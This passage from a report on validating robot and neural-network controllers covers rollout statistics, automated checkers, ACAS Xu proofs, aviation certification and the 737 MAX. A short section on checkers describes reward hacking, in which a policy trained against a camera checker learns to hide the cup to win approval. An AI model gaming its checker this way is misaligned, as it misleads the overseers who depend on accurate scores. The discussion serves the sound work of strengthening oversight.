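The wrong answers came from mistakes people made in an earlier study. For example, some learners had sent the taxi through the mud because they thought crossing it carried a smaller penalty than taking two extra actions. People in the erroneous-example group saw a route like this, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it.

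| Group | What learners did in each practice test | Took the first final test | Returned 24–36 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Predicted the route | 14 | 12 |
| Self-explanation | Predicted the route and explained why | 13 | 8 |
| Erroneous examples | Explained a wrong route, then corrected it | 12 | 10 |

The number of correct predictions did not differ significantly between the groups, either right after the lesson (p = 0.53) or a day or so later (p = 0.87). Narayan also measured "regret", how much worse the learner's predicted route was for the robot than the robot's best route. Regret gives some credit for a near miss, but it did not differ significantly either (p = 0.70 and p = 0.93).

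The thesis's abstract is more positive, stating that the findings suggest an improvement in how well people remember the policy. On average, both experimental groups gave more correct answers in the second test than in the first, while the control group gave fewer. But the differences in how much the groups changed were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct predictions and p = 0.23 for regret), and the self-explanation group's result came from only eight people. A test with groups this small could easily miss a useful benefit, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the techniques work.

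Narayan classified the style of reasoning in 25 learners' explanations. Fifteen of the learners mostly tried to work out what the robot gained and lost from different actions, and they predicted better than most of those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. Narayan acknowledges that people who naturally reason this way may be better at prediction anyway, so a teacher may not be able to pass the habit on.

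Thinking about rewards could also mislead a validator. Narayan's robots always took the best route for their rewards, so a learner who knew the rewards could work out the route. A robot run by a neural network may not have learned to take the best route, or may take it only in the conditions it was trained in. Someone taught only from good demonstrations knows what the robot is supposed to do but has had no practice in noticing when it does something else.

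### After-action review for AI

The US Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from training exercises. In a structured discussion, they compare what was supposed to happen with what happened, work out why, and decide what to learn from it. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapts the review for assessing learned agents and calls it AAR/AI.

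The review process has seven steps. A facilitator explains the setting and then the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the facilitator says what was supposed to happen, and the assessor describes what happened, suggests why, and records what they learned. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions. In later work by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts, and some used it to show that the agent's predictions were false.

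*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then compared people who used the process with people who didn't. The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken an AI class. They watched a learned agent play a game based on StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases.

The agent used neural networks to rank possible actions, predict what would happen next and estimate its chances of winning. Both groups could inspect part of the resulting tree of possible moves. They looked for ten bugs, all based on errors the agent had made naturally. In one, the agent predicted two new troops from a building that could produce only one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at 0.1% after one action and more than 99% after a very similar one.

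Everybody predicted the agent's next move before watching it, then described what the agent did. The AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

| Measure | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
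| Recall: share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision: share of reports that identified a bug | 18% | 12% |

These figures include partial credit for finding a bug without describing it fully. The AAR/AI group had higher precision as well as higher recall, so it did not find more bugs just by reporting more problems, although the evidence for the difference in precision was weaker (p = 0.046). More people found each of the ten bugs with the process than without it.

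Khanna and colleagues write that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. That figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The AAR/AI group's recall was about three times that of the other group, which is still a large effect and much clearer than any effect in the training experiments on specifications.

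Even the better group missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. Real faults might be even harder to spot, because the researchers exaggerated the bugs for the experiment after people in pilot tests rarely noticed subtler ones. However, the participants had only two hours, including a long tutorial, and nobody told them exactly what counted as a bug. Experienced assessors with more time might do considerably better.

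It is also unclear which part of the process helped. The AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. Within that group, people who labelled problems in terms of game concepts, AI concepts or counting errors tended to score higher. The labels may have helped them see patterns, or they may have written better labels because they already saw the patterns.

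Both groups had advantages that a validator might lack. They knew from the start that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, which presumably made them less likely to assume that nothing was wrong. They could also compare the agent's predictions with the rules of the game. A network that turns camera images directly into motor commands may produce no such predictions to check.

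*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a newer tool that shows synchronised videos from the viewpoints of the people and AI agents on a team. Users can ask a language model questions about what happened, such as why an agent continued an unnecessary action. The model uses a record of events and a document about the agents, so its answers depend on how accurately these sources describe the agents.

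None of these experiments compared people's predictions of learned agents with their predictions of other people, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from neural networks and how much from predicting anyone's behaviour in an unfamiliar task. The answer would matter to employers, who already trust supervisors to judge when a human colleague is about to make a mistake.

### Why the results cannot rank specifications and networks

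None of the experiments described here asked the same people to validate the same task from both a specification and a neural network. The 2023 comparison of trees, paragraphs and networks came closest, but its 34 participants calculated outputs and did not judge whether the controllers met anyone's needs.

We therefore can't tell from these scores which kind of robot is easier to judge. The specification experiments offered two or three possible answers and Tambwekar and colleagues offered five, so guessing would have produced different scores. Khanna and colleagues' participants searched freely for bugs, so the 23% in that study measures something different. The participants, their training and the difficulty of the tasks also varied.

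A deeper problem is that the correct verdicts on a rule and on a network can differ even when the task is the same. The grid robot's faulty rule is invalid, but a network could satisfy it and, on the same map, always take a route that stays well clear of everyone. A person who rejected the rule and approved the network's behaviour on that map would be right both times.

A fair experiment would give each participant both kinds of controller for closely matched tasks, in varying order. It would ask whether they would approve each controller for the same stated purpose. Half of each kind would be unacceptable, and the researchers would count wrong approvals separately from wrong rejections. They would also need to choose carefully which rollouts of the network to show, because that choice could determine the participants' verdicts.

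## What must a validator of neural network controllers know?

Most of the work of validating a neural network is choosing which rollouts to watch and deciding how much to conclude from them, which takes skill in test design and statistics. Software can score rollouts faster than a person and can sometimes prove facts about a network, but someone has to judge whether the scores are right and whether the proven facts are the ones that matter.

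### Designing a test

A test supports conclusions only about the conditions it samples. The validator therefore starts by defining the operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which the robot may work. For a robot that carries drinks in a care home, the domain might cover the lighting, floor surfaces, types of cup, number of people nearby and what may change while the robot is moving.

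The validator also has to decide how often to test each condition. Suppose the robot does 90% of its work by day, and succeeds in 98% of daytime runs but only 70% of those at night. In use, it will succeed 95.2% of the time. A test with equal numbers of day and night runs would give about 84%, and a test during office hours would give about 98%. To estimate the overall rate, the validator should sample conditions in proportion to their use. To find out whether the robot is safe at night, they need more night runs than proportional sampling would give, and should report the day and night rates separately.

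Testers can easily overlook changes that happen partway through a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affect 14 policies that control a simulated robot arm. The researchers ran each of 8,000 test cases twice, with the same starting state and the same actions until the arm came close to a chosen object. They then left the scene alone in one run and made a single change in the other, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle. Pairing the runs separates failures that the change caused from failures that would have happened anyway.

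Every policy did worse after the change, by an average of 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and some problems were larger than these averages show. The success rate of MolmoAct2, one of the best policies, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed 1,336 tasks that it had previously completed, and completed 264 that it had previously failed. Another policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when its sensors became noisy. The size of a change also mattered. For one policy, success rates differed by 36.4 points between two versions of moving the destination container, so defining an operating domain as "objects may move" is too vague without specifying how far. These results come from simulation, and the losses on real robots could be larger or smaller.

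Zhang and colleagues chose their cases without looking at any policy's results, and they counted runs in which the robot never got close enough to trigger the change. A validator should do the same, because picking cases after seeing the results or dropping awkward runs can raise a robot's success rate without improving the robot.

The validator should also set the criteria for success before the first run. "Put the cup on the shelf" doesn't specify how long the robot may take, whether it may drop the cup first, or how to count a run that a nervous tester stops. According to Wan and colleagues, many simulated benchmarks check only the final state, so a robot can pass after doing something unacceptable on the way. They report that, across the benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

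A scorer who knows which policy is the new one may judge it more kindly. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a network of evaluators who avoid this bias with double-blind comparisons. Each evaluator chooses the tasks and settings, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The researchers combined more than 600 of these comparisons into a ranking of seven policies, each of which could attempt many different tasks. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that exhaustive testing produced a ranking closer to RoboArena's than to the one from conventional tests at a single site.

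Letting evaluators choose their tasks adds variety but makes it harder to tell why a policy lost. *RoboColosseum* points out that RoboArena's design does not suit experiments that change one factor at a time, and that all its comparisons used one type of robot. A paired test like Zhang and colleagues' is better for finding causes.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough. The Bradley–Terry model, which *RoboColosseum* mentions in connection with language models, is a common way to turn comparisons into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength s, and policy A beats policy B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so A has a 75% chance of winning whether the strengths are 3 and 1 or 300 and 100. A could therefore win three-quarters of its comparisons and still drop most of the cups.

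Besides sampling normal conditions, a validator should try to make the robot fail. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) distinguishes testing from falsification. Testing, as the paper uses the term, generates inputs that exercise as much of the network as possible, but tends to ignore how the network's decisions affect the rest of the system. Falsification varies conditions in a simulator, such as the positions of objects and lights, until the whole system breaks a requirement.

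The share of runs that fail during a search is not the robot's failure rate. A search might find 50 crashes in 200 simulated runs because it keeps steering the robot towards wet corners, but this doesn't mean the robot will crash on a quarter of its journeys. The validator needs a random sample to estimate how often the robot fails and a search to learn how it fails, and should keep the two sets of results separate.

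### How much a set of rollouts proves

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts drawn at random from its operating domain. Its success rate in the test is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The ends of the interval are the true rates at which a robot would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring 18 or more (the lower end) or 18 or fewer (the upper end). If the robot succeeded in 180 of 200 rollouts, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 94%.

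Twenty rollouts are rarely enough to compare two robots either. If a second robot succeeds in 14 of 20, the gap is 20 percentage points, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24. This means that two equally good robots would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time.

Developers often save several versions of a network during training and keep the one that tests best, which makes small samples even more misleading. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets 20 rollouts. There is a 90% chance that at least one will succeed in 18 or more. To get an unbiased estimate, the validator should test the chosen version on new rollouts.

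For safety, the validator usually wants to know how rare failures are. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate p is about 3/n. This bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

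| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at five minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Under 2 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 1 in a million, it would take about 3 million trials, or more than 28 years of continuous testing on one robot.

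Even a robot that meets the target may not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A validator who wants to allow one failure needs to plan about 4,700 trials to show the same limit. They can't plan 3,000 trials and add more after a failure, because these calculations are valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. Wan and colleagues point to statistical methods that remain valid when the tester decides during testing whether to continue. They also recommend reporting the number of independent rollouts behind every success rate, so that other people can calculate the interval.

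The trials must also be independent. Suppose a validator runs 300 trials in each of ten kitchens. If the robot always fails in kitchens with a mirrored cupboard, and one kitchen in ten has one, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten has one. If the validator sees no failures, the bound on the share of kitchens where the robot fails is about 26%, because the 3,000 trials cover only ten kitchens.

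These bounds apply only to the conditions that the validator sampled. If the 3,000 trials took place on dry floors, they support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 only on dry floors. If 5% of runs in real use are on wet floors, where the robot fails one time in ten, those runs alone give an overall failure rate of 1 in 200, five times the supposed limit. More trials on dry floors would tighten the bound but not correct this error. Zhang and colleagues' results show the same problem. With 8,000 runs, the sampling error on MolmoAct2's 80.3% would be less than one point if the runs were independent, but a single change to the scene lowered that figure by 13.4 points.

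Retraining undermines the bound for a similar reason. It changes the network's weights, so the earlier rollouts sample only the old network's behaviour. The new network may behave similarly, but that is an engineer's judgement, which the formula doesn't include. Even if the overall success rate stays the same, the failures may move from empty corridors to crowded ones.

The validator can usefully rerun the old test cases to look for tasks that the robot used to complete and now fails. But if the developers used those cases in training, success on them no longer shows how the robot will handle new ones. To make a new claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the validator needs a new set of trials or other strong evidence that the change was harmless.

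### Judging automated checkers

Someone or something also has to score these rollouts. In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues use "verifier" for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including a person. They compare verifiers on availability, meaning how early and often they can give a verdict and how few resources that takes, and on credibility, meaning how much we can learn about the task from a high score. Across the methods they surveyed, credibility fell as availability rose.

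| Source of the verdict | Example | Availability | How a bad run can get a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Choosing the better of two rollouts | Slow and expensive | The scorer misses something or applies a different standard |
| A written rule | Checking an object's final position | Cheap once the system knows the state | The rule leaves something out, or the sensors are wrong |
| A trained model | A vision-language model that watches a video | Cheap and frequent | The run is unlike the model's training data |
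| The robot's own model | Its uncertainty about its next action | Almost free | The failure looks familiar to the robot |

The categories help a validator decide what to ask. For a written rule, they need to know whether anyone checked it against the task. In Code-as-Monitor, one of the systems in the survey, a model writes the code that monitors the robot. Its developers test whether the code runs, but not whether it captures what the task requires. One safety filter comes with a mathematical proof that the robot will stay within safe limits, but the experiments replaced the function in the proof with a neural network approximation. The researchers skipped the step that would have extended the proof to the approximation.

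A robot's own confidence is the easiest signal to misread, and the most tempting to use because it is so easy to obtain. High confidence may mean that the robot has encountered similar situations before, but the robot can also be highly confident while repeating a mistake it made in those situations.

Researchers measure a checker's errors in three ways. Most often, they compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on a fixed set of rollouts. They can also use the checker to train a policy and see whether the policy gets better at the task, or search for rollouts that the checker wrongly approves.

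A checker can agree with people most of the time and still be bad at detecting failures. Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 1,000 rollouts. A checker catches 30 of the failures and wrongly rejects 48 of the 960 successes, so it agrees with the correct verdict 94.2% of the time. Approving every run would score 96%. The validator therefore needs separate counts of missed failures and wrongly rejected successes. The first checker misses a quarter of the failures, and only 30 of its 78 rejections are correct.

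Wan and colleagues identify other gaps in a simple agreement rate. Besides not accounting for people's own mistakes, it often lacks a confidence interval, and it holds only for the kind of rollout tested. The developers of GE-Sim 2.0 scored the same checker on recorded and model-generated videos, and its accuracy differed by eight points. A validator who plans to use generated videos needs to know the checker's error rate on them.

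How accurate a checker needs to be depends on its use. Some average error may be tolerable when the checker ranks finished policies. But when developers train a policy to maximise the checker's score, training favours any behaviour that the checker wrongly scores highly. If a camera-based checker approves whenever the cup is out of sight behind the cupboard door, the robot may learn to hide the cup.

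Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of checkers not used in training. If the original checker's score rises from 60 to 90 and the panel's from 60 to 70, the panel confirms only a third of the gain. This is a sensible test, but it works only if the panel doesn't share the original checker's blind spot, and several vision-language models could all miss the cup behind the door. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from language models, and there is no shared benchmark yet for how easily robot policies can exploit different checkers.

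Retraining also disrupts checkers that raise an alarm while the robot is working. Some of them use conformal prediction, a method that sets the alarm threshold from past runs with known outcomes. For example, a developer might choose a threshold that wrongly flags only 5% of successful runs. The 5% holds if future runs come from the same distribution as the past ones. A new policy changes that distribution, so the developer has to set the threshold again.

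Language models are now candidates for this job too. In *AIVV*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) had three of them vote on whether alarms from a simulated underwater vehicle were real faults. A statistical monitor predicted the vehicle's heading and raised an alarm when the sensor reading differed too much from the prediction, which could also happen because of sharp turns or noise. The models played a requirements engineer, a failure manager and a system engineer, and at least two had to agree before the system confirmed a fault.

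The researchers ran each of three missions 75 times with different random noise. The full system handled the faults and false alarms correctly in 100% of runs when the vehicle was hovering, 89% when it was following a mapping pattern and 93% in a more complex mission. The monitor alone did so in 45%, 0% and 0% of runs, respectively.

These are large improvements, but they depended on which language model had which role. When the researchers tried four other arrangements of the same five models (two of which adjusted the monitor), the success rate was 93% in one and 44% to 56% in the others. A validator who approved the system would have to retest it after swapping a single model. The experiment also covered only one measurement, heading, and planted one fault in each mission, always at the same time step. Even the perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of about 4%, by the 3/n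 rule.

If the language models wrongly dismiss an alarm, they could also make the monitor less likely to detect the next real fault. After a dismissal, the system adjusts a copy of the monitor and replaces the original with the copy if the copy no longer flags the reading. Kwon and colleagues call the models' work validation, but the models compare sensor data with written requirements, which is closer to verification.

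### What ACAS Xu shows about proving properties

Instead of sampling rollouts, engineers can sometimes prove that a network has a certain property. A typical property is "for every input in this range, the output is in that range". A sound proof of such a property also covers inputs in the range that nobody tested. The validator must then judge whether the property is worth proving.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It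 scores five options: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice of network depends on the previous advice and on how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height.

*Reluplex* (2017) describes how researchers proved properties of these networks. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations could rule out a fault between the tested points.

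The method, also called Reluplex, looks for a counterexample. To prove that an output never exceeds 1, it searches for an input that makes the output greater than 1. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Take a tiny network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x is between 0 and 1. The first term equals x and the second equals 0, so the output is x and can't exceed 1. If we ask instead whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1, the search finds an example, x = 0.5.

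The difficulty is the number of cases. Each unit of the form max(0, x), called a ReLU, either passes its input on or outputs zero. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of them, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Once each unit's case is fixed, the remaining problem is linear algebra with upper and lower limits. To avoid trying every combination, Reluplex starts with a trial solution, repairs the units whose values don't fit, and splits a unit into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest.

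The researchers proved three kinds of property: the networks don't advise unnecessary turns, they give consistent advice across certain regions, and they don't advise strong turns when the aircraft will not be at the same height for some time. But the software used rounded arithmetic for speed, and although the researchers monitored the rounding errors, they could not guarantee that these never affected a result.

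A greater limitation is that each property concerns a single decision. Bak and Tran describe a property from the original work that requires the system to command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would always satisfy this property. But the aircraft could still collide with the intruder, because it would swing back and forth by three degrees and drift only about 140 feet sideways over a mile.

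That example is hypothetical, but *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports real failures. Bak and Tran found them by analysing the closed loop, in which the network's advice moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the network's next input. They worked backwards from dangerous states, in which two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each dangerous state, their software calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the network would have given the advice that led there. It repeated this step until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins.

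To keep the number of cases finite, the researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network. If no backward path reached the start of an encounter, the rounded system was safe. Otherwise, they used finer rounding until they found encounters in which the original networks also led the aircraft into danger. They found such encounters even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

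The failures were in an early prototype, so they are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu, and they don't contradict the Reluplex proofs. The proved properties allowed unacceptable behaviour, so the networks could satisfy all of them and still let aircraft come too close. As with the grid robot's faulty rule, a proof is only as useful as the requirement behind it. Someone verifying a neural network must therefore still validate a specification, with all the difficulties that people had in the experiments on formal rules.

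Bak and Tran's own requirement is much closer to what an aircraft operator needs, but someone has to validate it too. They checked the separation once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second, the top speed in the analysis, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could pass through the 500-foot danger zone undetected. The failures Bak and Tran found are still valid, but this gap matters for any proof of safety, and they explain how to extend the method to continuous time. The requirement also doesn't cover mountains or intruders that turn.

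Sun and colleagues set a similar requirement for a ground robot that steers using laser measurements. Their method finds starting points from which the robot will never hit an obstacle. It assumes that the map of obstacles is complete and that the laser scanner always faces the same way, so a validator would have to check both in the real building. The requirement covers safety but not liveness.

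### Where the properties come from

Somebody must supply the properties that verification software checks, and Sun and colleagues considered the lack of widely accepted specifications the first obstacle to verifying neural networks. Specifications are especially hard to write for a robot that uses a camera. "The distance is less than 500 feet" can be written as a range of numbers, but nobody can write "there is a child in the picture" as a range of brightness for each pixel.

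*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared properties written by experts with properties that software generated from data. Its examples come from computer networking, not robotics. In one task, a neural network predicted the speed of a data connection from four earlier measurements. The experts wrote rules such as "if the speed has been rising steadily, it will keep rising". These rules were right 89.6% of the time when they applied, but they covered few situations, and their recall was only 38.9%. The generated properties applied to almost every data point but were right only 71.9% of the time. The experts couldn't write any properties for tasks with 78 and 4,096 inputs.

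Generated properties could help a validator notice odd behaviour. In one case, they revealed that a network predicted a sharp fall in speed after a steady rise. But the properties describe what usually happened in the data, which may not be what should happen. If most drivers in a set of recordings pass too close to cyclists, software could turn that into a property, and a network that passed too close would satisfy it.

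AutoSpec also attaches a statistical guarantee to each property, which shows why a validator should ask what data any percentage was calculated on. With 50,000 independent samples and a measured accuracy of 97%, the formula gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 96.45%. But the accuracy is calculated over all the data points, and a property counts as wrong only on those where it applies and is false. A property that applied to 1% of the data and was wrong every time would therefore be 99% accurate. The formula also assumes that the property was chosen without using the data, but the software calculates the accuracy on the same data it used to generate the property.

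In the task with 4,096 inputs, all the generated properties met their guarantees when Jin and colleagues tested them on new data. But together, the properties were correct for only 43% of the data points they covered.

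## How does aviation train and qualify its checkers?

Most people who approve aircraft software qualify through an engineering degree, years of experience and an appointment. Test pilots, who judge an aircraft by flying it, must also complete a long specialist course. Aviation has no training as formal for people who judge whether a written specification meets its users' needs, although its software standards describe in detail the evidence they should look for.

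### Engineers and company delegates

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. Its engineers can't examine every drawing and line of code, so it authorises people outside the agency, including designated engineering representatives (DERs), to make some findings on its behalf. According to the FAA's 2008 page *Designated Engineering Representative (DER)*, a DER needs an engineering degree or the equivalent, technical knowledge and experience. Company DERs approve technical data only for their employer, while consultant DERs are self-employed.

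Applicants must now meet the qualifications in Order 8000.95, according to the FAA's *Become a DER* (2025). In 2013, the FAA's *Become a Designee* stated that selecting and appointing a qualified applicant should take less than 90 days. That is enough time to check applicants' competence but not to train them, so they have to learn the work in their earlier jobs.

Large manufacturers can instead hold an organisation designation authorisation (ODA), which lets a unit of their own employees act for the FAA. The blog post *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, by the consultancy JDA Solutions, claims that an FAA order of 1 October 2025 will phase out individual DERs in favour of such organisations. It says DERs could do in weeks what might take the agency months, partly because they had worked with the same FAA engineers for years. In Europe, aircraft design companies must have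 an independent checking function, whose engineers verify that a design complies with the rules before the company declares that it does.

Delegates often know the product better than the regulator does. But they work for, or are paid by, the company whose design they check, and their knowledge helps the regulator only if they pass it on.

### How delegated checking failed on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused a flight control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its requirements specified, so checking the software against those requirements would not have revealed the danger.

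Part of the failure was a lack of information. Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, but later raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators that reported in October 2019, found that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Better-trained engineers might have asked more questions, but they could not have learned from any course about a change that was missing from the documents they received.

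In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the outcome catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and technical training would not have protected them from it.

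Skill was also lacking, particularly in human factors, the study of how people perform when they use machines. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unintended activation within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure and the alerts that came with it. A specialist could have questioned that test without knowing about the 2012 simulator session. The international team also recommended that the FAA check whether its office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists.

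Congress responded to all three problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. To improve expertise, the Act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain specialists, including experts in software and human factors, and told the FAA to set up recurrent training for its certification staff. The authorisation permitted this spending but did not itself provide the money, and the Act left the content of the training to the FAA.

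The Act also requires the FAA to approve each new member of a design company's ODA unit, and protects the members' right to contact the agency directly. If a system can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, the manufacturer must disclose how it works and how it can fail. A robot manufacturer that hired excellent validators but gave them no such access or protection could repeat much of what went wrong at Boeing.

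### What reviewers check in a formal specification

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives according to how serious a failure would be. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them. Engineers break the system's requirements down into high-level and low-level software requirements, write the code from these, and show that each stage complies with the one before.

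RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011) explains how mathematical proof can meet some of these objectives. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a company that wanted to rely on proof before DO-333 came out had to justify it as an alternative method.

Members of the group that drafted the supplement described its proposed contents in 2010. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, explain that the applicant has to show three things about the method itself:

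- The notation has a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
- The analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- Someone has described and justified every assumption, such as the range of the input data.

The rounded arithmetic in the early proofs for ACAS Xu might not have met the soundness condition. But even a sound proof can be about the wrong requirement, so the applicant must also show that each formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement, meaning that anything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the English requirement. For the grid robot, a formula that requires more distance from opponents than the English does is conservative, but one that drops the requirement after step 20 is not. Brown and colleagues warn that it may be hard to show that a formula is conservative if it differs greatly from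 the English.

A proof also can't show that no requirement is missing. The draft therefore called for evidence that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. If applicants couldn't show this, they had to measure how much of the code the tests exercised, because untested code may point to a missing requirement.

This check should lead a reviewer to notice that the faulty grid rule doesn't specify how far the robot must stay from opponents at step 21. But the check wouldn't reveal an omission such as the flower bed, which appears in neither the inputs nor the outputs.

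Reviewers must use judgement for derived requirements, which engineers add during design and can't trace back to a higher-level requirement. According to Brown and colleagues, formal methods cannot show that such a requirement is correctly defined or has a reason to exist. Testing also remains mandatory. A proof about the source code applies to the aircraft only if the proven property still holds after that code is translated into the code that the onboard computer runs.

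In *DO-333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller show what evidence three methods of formal analysis would produce for an aircraft's flight guidance system. This is close to a training example for reviewers. It can teach them what a good submission looks like, but they would need examples with faults to practice rejecting bad ones.

### The shortage of training in formal methods

In 2013, shortly after the supplement came out, researchers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins interviewed 31 people in the US aerospace industry about why formal methods were not more common. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports 120 answers. Education was the most common category, with 27 answers from 20 people, ahead of tools and cost. Earlier surveys had not emphasised it.

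Most of these comments were calls for general education, more experts or training in how to use formal analysis. Three were specifically for training in how to evaluate formal evidence for certification. Interviewees also said that certification authorities were unfamiliar with the techniques and reluctant to change. A company might produce a valid proof that nobody at the authority felt able to accept. It would be worse if the authority accepted a flawed proof because it looked impressive.

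This is weak evidence about regulators, because only one interviewee worked for the FAA, while 11 worked for Rockwell Collins. The researchers also chose people with a known interest in formal methods or experience with them. The survey is 13 years old, and some interviewees complained that they got no certification credit for formal methods, which may have been because the supplement was so new.

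Davis suggests teaching formal methods to undergraduates and running courses for working engineers. She distinguishes between the general awareness managers need, the skills of users and the knowledge of experts. Reviewers don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because they may never write a proof but have to recognise an unjustified assumption in someone else's.

### TCAS II, a specification for pilots to read

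Leveson's research group tried to reduce the need for training by designing a formal notation that pilots and engineers could read. They used it for TCAS II, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. Since 1983, the official description of TCAS II had been a mixture of English and low-level pseudocode, a simplified programming language.

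In 1990, a committee from industry and government began to write proper requirements in English, while Leveson's group worked on a formal version as an experiment. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) reports that the committee abandoned its own version and adopted the formal one. *TCAS specification*, slides on a later study, gives the specification's length as about 400 pages.

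The notation, RSML, describes the system as a set of states. For example, TCAS may classify another aircraft as a threat, a potential threat or other traffic. Tables specify when it changes from one state to another. In simplified form, the table for a potential threat looks like this:

| Condition | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is airborne | True | True |
| It meets the range criteria | True | True |
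| It reports its altitude | True | False |
| It meets the altitude criteria | True | Any |
| Our own aircraft is below 15,500 feet | Any | True |

The reader reads down one column at a time. If every entry in a column matches the situation, the other aircraft is a potential threat. The table is equivalent to a logical formula with several "ands" and an "or", but the reader doesn't have to match brackets. Some engineers told the researchers they liked the tables because they were similar to logic tables the engineers already used.

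Pilots, airline representatives, manufacturers and FAA staff reviewed the specification as it developed. Most were not software engineers, and Leveson and colleagues report that people who knew little or nothing about computers found errors in the specification. This is some of the best evidence that a formal specification can be useful to people without formal training. Unlike the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, these reviewers knew the subject well and worked on a real system over a long period.

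However, the researchers don't report how many errors the reviewers missed. They say an experiment was still needed to test the hypothesis that people find more errors in a notation close to their own way of thinking. Successful reviews of one document also can't show how much the notation helped and how much the reviewers' knowledge of aircraft did.

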